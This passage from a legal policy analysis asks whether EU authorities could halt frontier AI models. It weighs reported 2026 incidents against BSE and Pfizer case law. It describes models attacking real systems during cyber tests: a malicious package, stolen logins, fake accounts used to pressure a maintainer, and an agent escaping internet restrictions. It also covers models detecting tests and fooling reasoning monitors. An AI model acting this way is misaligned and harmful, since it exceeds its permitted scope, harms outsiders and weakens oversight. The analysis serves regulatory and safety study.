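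The three investigators worked for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. The agreed scope excluded how far the break-in went and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. An internal model did most of the attacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model they name, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's separate summary (2026). The Commission could use little of this evidence directly if it wanted to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol.

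Anthropic's own assessment, published in September 2026, covers four incidents in which Claude models entered outside systems during seven test runs. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic reran the incident from key points with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

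Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. In reruns it engaged with the company's site about 69% of the time. A notice forbidding access cut that to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four incidents that a model had goals beyond its exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight.

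The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately connected its tests to the internet. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that seven models made 122 runs at two of the exercises in July 2026, and that AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI (2026) reports no real-world harm.

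AISI's researchers then replayed that incident in a simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, although when asked directly it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. Even after the researchers inserted a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. They also tested eight models in 100 other simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 8% or fewer.

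### How the file compares with BSE and *Pfizer*

The Commission's evidence in case A is better on cause than it was in the BSE case, but much worse on harm. In March 1996 British scientists had identified ten patients with a fatal disease but had no direct evidence of its cause. In case A, logs record what the model did and researchers have reproduced the behaviour, but nobody has fallen ill or died.

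The rat study in *Pfizer* is a closer match. It showed that a resistance gene could pass between bacteria in a living gut, but not that it passed between farm animals and people. AISI's simulated exercises are similar evidence. The real break-ins go further and are comparable to observing the gene pass from a pig to a farmer.

The file has little evidence for the last step, from a break-in to a catastrophe. In 1998 the Council knew that doctors were already running out of drugs for certain hospital infections, so it could say what would happen if resistance spread. None of the three AI investigations shows a model causing or attempting mass harm. The models were trying to get a better result in their exercises.

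The Commission should therefore define the risk narrowly. It could claim that the model may attack a hospital's computers while carrying out a task. That is close to what happened, because one of the systems that installed the malicious package could have belonged to a hospital, so the claim would probably satisfy *Pfizer*'s rule against relying on conjecture. The same evidence would not support a claim that the model may end human civilisation, which depends on many more steps that nobody has observed.

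The file is large, but its expert advice still needs work. METR and Redwood took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Anthropic examined its own models. AISI investigated an incident that its own test settings had helped to cause. Their findings are still credible, especially Anthropic's, since a company has little reason to exaggerate its product's faults. But judges have become less willing to excuse missing consultation, so the Commission should ask its scientific panel for a reasoned opinion and have the AI Office repeat the main experiments.

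The panel might confirm the findings but advise waiting for more data. The Commission could still act, as the Council did with virginiamycin, if it accepted the panel's facts and disagreed only about how much risk to tolerate. It would have a good reason not to wait, because Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this serious. But if the Commission disagreed with the panel about whether the replays were sound, it would need its own scientific reasons.

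### What the developer would answer

The developer would probably argue first that the tests were faulty. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had run offline as intended. Running tests offline could prevent a repeat in a laboratory, but customers often give agents internet access, and AISI's incident involved no such error. The BSE judgments also help the Commission, because the Court treated carelessness in slaughterhouses as part of the danger.

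The developer's stronger argument is that these models were following instructions to hack something. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when customers ask for ordinary work. All three investigations concerned hacking exercises, so the Commission would need its own experiments to show that the behaviour also occurs in ordinary work.

The developer would also say that incidents are rare. Anthropic initially found three in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. But in AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. In *Staebelow*, tests likewise found BSE far less often at ordinary slaughter than in the culls, and the Court upheld the culls. A judge would want to know how often customers create conditions like AISI's, but none of these investigations shows that.

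The developer's best defence is that the testers had switched the safeguards off, because the order would restrict the model as customers use it. According to Anthropic, the filters on its generally available model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. If the model in case A has equally good filters, much of the evidence concerns a version that is not on sale.

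The Commission could ask whether every customer gets those filters, including the selected partners who, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), receive some models first. It could also point out that a monitor Anthropic tested, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated. These answers justify an order to keep effective filters on for everyone, but they do much less to justify withdrawing a model whose filters work.

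The developer could also argue that newer models are safer. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5.1 attempted an attack in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. But Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer Claude models behaved better or had become better at recognising a test of their behaviour. OpenAI's newer models did worse, with rates rising from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. A safer successor also doesn't make the older model safe. If anything, it makes withdrawing the older model easier to defend, because customers can switch to the newer one.

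### How far could the Commission go in case A?

The mildest order would require live monitoring and automatic blocking for every customer. This would address the danger directly and leave the model on sale. The extra computing required is also known, since OpenAI put it at about 20% of the work its new monitoring system covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

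A restriction on one capability would go further. For eight weeks, say, the developer could not let the model carry out long unsupervised tasks with internet access, though people could still use it to translate or check code. This is more practical than ordering the developer to remove the model's hacking ability, which overlaps heavily with its ability to program. The developer would reply that clear instructions protect people just as well. The reruns of Opus 4.7 support that, but the replays of Mythos 5 contradict it, so the Commission would have to establish which of them the developer's model resembles. The Commission could also cite Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), which reports that researchers expect better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

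Proportionality would be a serious obstacle to full withdrawal, because people who use the model for translation would lose it over what it did in a hacking exercise. The Commission could ban all British beef in 1996 because infected cows looked like healthy ones and nobody could tell them apart using the UK's records. But an AI developer can usually tell a request for a translation from a ten-hour unsupervised session on the internet. To defend a withdrawal, the Commission would have to show that the developer could not separate the dangerous uses from the harmless ones, or had refused to.

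OpenAI's conduct is good evidence against another argument the developer might make, that even a short halt is unworkable. On 20 September 2026 an agent in training got round its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), so it had accepted a costly halt without waiting for a disaster. It had also said the pause would end once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and testers had made further attacks on the system. A precautionary order could set the same conditions.

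OpenAI adopted a precautionary rule of its own in August. When a monitor raises an alert, staff must pause the training run or evaluation unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A developer with such a rule would find it awkward to argue in court that nobody should stop a model on incomplete evidence.

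The September pause is a weaker precedent for taking a product away from customers, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's public programming interface kept running and the company chose the timing and scope. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed, so an authority should check that a developer can carry out a halt before relying on one.

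The percentages below are the author's judgment of how likely the General Court would be to uphold each measure in case A, assuming the Commission had the legal power to adopt it.

| Measure | Developer's best objection | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring and blocking for every customer | It already does this | 85% |
| Eight-week stop on long unsupervised tasks with internet access | Filters or clear instructions protect equally well | 70% |
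| Withdrawal of the whole model for three months | Most uses have nothing to do with the danger | 40% |
| Withdrawal with no end date | A later version or better filters may remove the danger | 15% |

The eight-week stop and the three-month withdrawal would expire long before a judgment. The developer's practical remedy would be interim relief, but the court would probably refuse it, because judges weighing public safety against a large company's revenue have usually chosen safety.

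### Case B: a model with no incidents

In case B the Commission has theoretical arguments that a sufficiently capable system would resist human control, surveys showing that many researchers are worried, and forecasts of rapid progress. The Commission could use this material to decide that it will tolerate very little risk of a catastrophe, and to justify asking experts to investigate. But the material would not show that this particular model might cause a catastrophe, so the order would fail in court because the risk is purely hypothetical.

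The Commission's best defence of the halt would rely on *Alpharma*, in which the Council banned bacitracin zinc partly on evidence about other antibiotics. The Commission could argue that the model in case B was trained with methods similar to those used for models that have broken into real systems. AISI's results weaken this argument. The eight models it tested attempted attacks in between 0% and 60% of runs, and such varied results are a poor basis for assumptions about an untested model. In *Alpharma*, the company's own expert had accepted the inference from one antibiotic to another, whereas here the developer could cite Opus 5.5 as evidence against a similar inference.

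Forecasts are more useful when they extend a measured trend. AISI has found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own doubles every few months. This trend would be relevant if the Commission feared that criminals would use the model, because a more capable model would help them more. It does not indicate whether a model will attack anyone without instructions.

Still, the lack of incidents is weak evidence of safety. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth break-in, and a developer that looks less carefully may find nothing. The AI Office should therefore evaluate the model, which it can do without proof of danger.

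The author estimates that a restriction in case B would have about a 5% chance of surviving in court, whatever its length, and a decision to evaluate the model about a 90% chance. If the evaluation then reproduced the behaviour that AISI saw in Mythos 5, a narrow restriction might have an even chance. The evidence for it would come from simulations and not from a real incident, which is roughly the kind of evidence the Council had when it relied on the rat study.

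### Case C: a dangerous model that nobody can buy

A model can harm outsiders without being on sale, as the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack did. Internal use can also reveal dangers that tests miss. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's existing evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. The next month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", Axios reported.

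The scientific evidence in case C could therefore be nearly as good as in case A. It would be harder to obtain, because outside experts can study an internal model only if the developer lets them or the AI Office can compel access. The Commission would also have trouble defending a decision based on company results it had not checked. In *Pfizer*, by contrast, the manufacturer had sold its additive for thirty years, so independent scientists could study it.

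Proportionality would be less of an obstacle than for a product on sale, because ordinary customers would lose nothing immediately. The developer could argue that it needs to run the model to find its faults, as OpenAI did when it used failures from its long-running model to build new evaluations. An order could let researchers study the model in isolation while stopping other internal use.

The developer could also argue that an order is unnecessary because companies pause voluntarily. OpenAI's September pause was its second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. But a company that does this decides when to resume, and its competitors need not pause. Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause.

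The order is most likely to fail for lack of a legal power, because the AI Act has gaps on research and internal use. The Commission would also struggle to enforce an order if the computers and staff are in California, since its main leverage is over access to the EU market.

In the author's judgment, an order to stop using the model internally would have about a 15% chance of surviving a court challenge. An interim order keeping the model off the EU market until the developer showed it could contain it would have about a 60% chance, if release was close and there were signs that the developer had neglected its duties on systemic risk. That order would not prevent the model from escaping the laboratory in the meantime.

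### Where the comparison with products breaks down

*Pfizer* concerned a feed additive that scientists could study in a laboratory and authorities could remove from farms. AI models differ from feed additives in several ways, only some of which would help a developer challenge a halt.

Researchers have no agreed method for estimating the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. AISI's 60% is the share of simulated runs in which one model attempted an attack after earlier attempts at the exercise had failed. Other exercises would give different figures, and nobody knows how to convert any of them into a yearly probability of catastrophe. The Commission could still show that the risk was more than conjecture, because the courts do not require a number. Proportionality would be harder to judge, because a three-month withdrawal may be reasonable if it avoids a one-in-a-hundred chance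 of catastrophe but absurd if the chance is one in a billion. Judges would probably check only that the Commission had considered the consequences of acting and of not acting. This would make it easier for the Commission to win, but winning would give little assurance that its decision was right.

Testing is also less reliable for language models than for antibiotics, because a model may act differently when it is being studied. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so its attacks may be a poor guide to what it would do on the real internet. The opposite problem arises when a model recognises that its behaviour is being tested and holds back. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted in only 2% of runs, but newer Claude models did so much more often, which makes their good results harder to trust.

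If the Commission treats bad results as evidence of danger and good results as a sign that the model recognised the test, the developer has no way to show that the model is safe. The General Court ruled out purely hypothetical risks in *Pfizer* for much the same reason. To avoid this objection, the Commission should specify in the order what would end the halt. It could ask for good results in tests that the model cannot tell from ordinary work, or for several months of closely monitored, incident-free use by a few customers.

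A halt also becomes less effective as other models catch up. AISI found that recent models with published weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Within about half a year, a criminal might be able to download a model with comparable hacking ability from a server outside the EU. The developer would argue that this makes the halt unsuitable. The Court has accepted measures that only reduce a danger, such as the cattle cull, so the argument should not defeat an eight-week restriction, but it would grow stronger with each month of a longer one.

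Halting a general-purpose AI model could give up much larger benefits than in the earlier cases. Virginiamycin made animals grow faster, and farmers found other ways to raise them. People use a general-purpose model for many kinds of work, including work that makes other people safer. AISI's engineers, for example, have used frontier models to look for security weaknesses in their research platform. If the Commission withdrew such a model, a European hospital could lose a tool for finding weaknesses in its systems while attackers elsewhere kept similar tools. After *BASF Agro*, the Commission would have to consider such losses before acting.

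The Commission would also have to consider what customers would use instead. The General Court was lenient about substitutes in *Bayer CropScience*, but the Commission would have less excuse for ignoring them here, because AISI has tested eight models on the same exercises. If the Commission withdrew a model that attempted attacks in 7% of runs, and customers switched to one that attempted them in 32%, the developer of the withdrawn model could cite those published figures to argue that the Commission had ignored a relevant factor.
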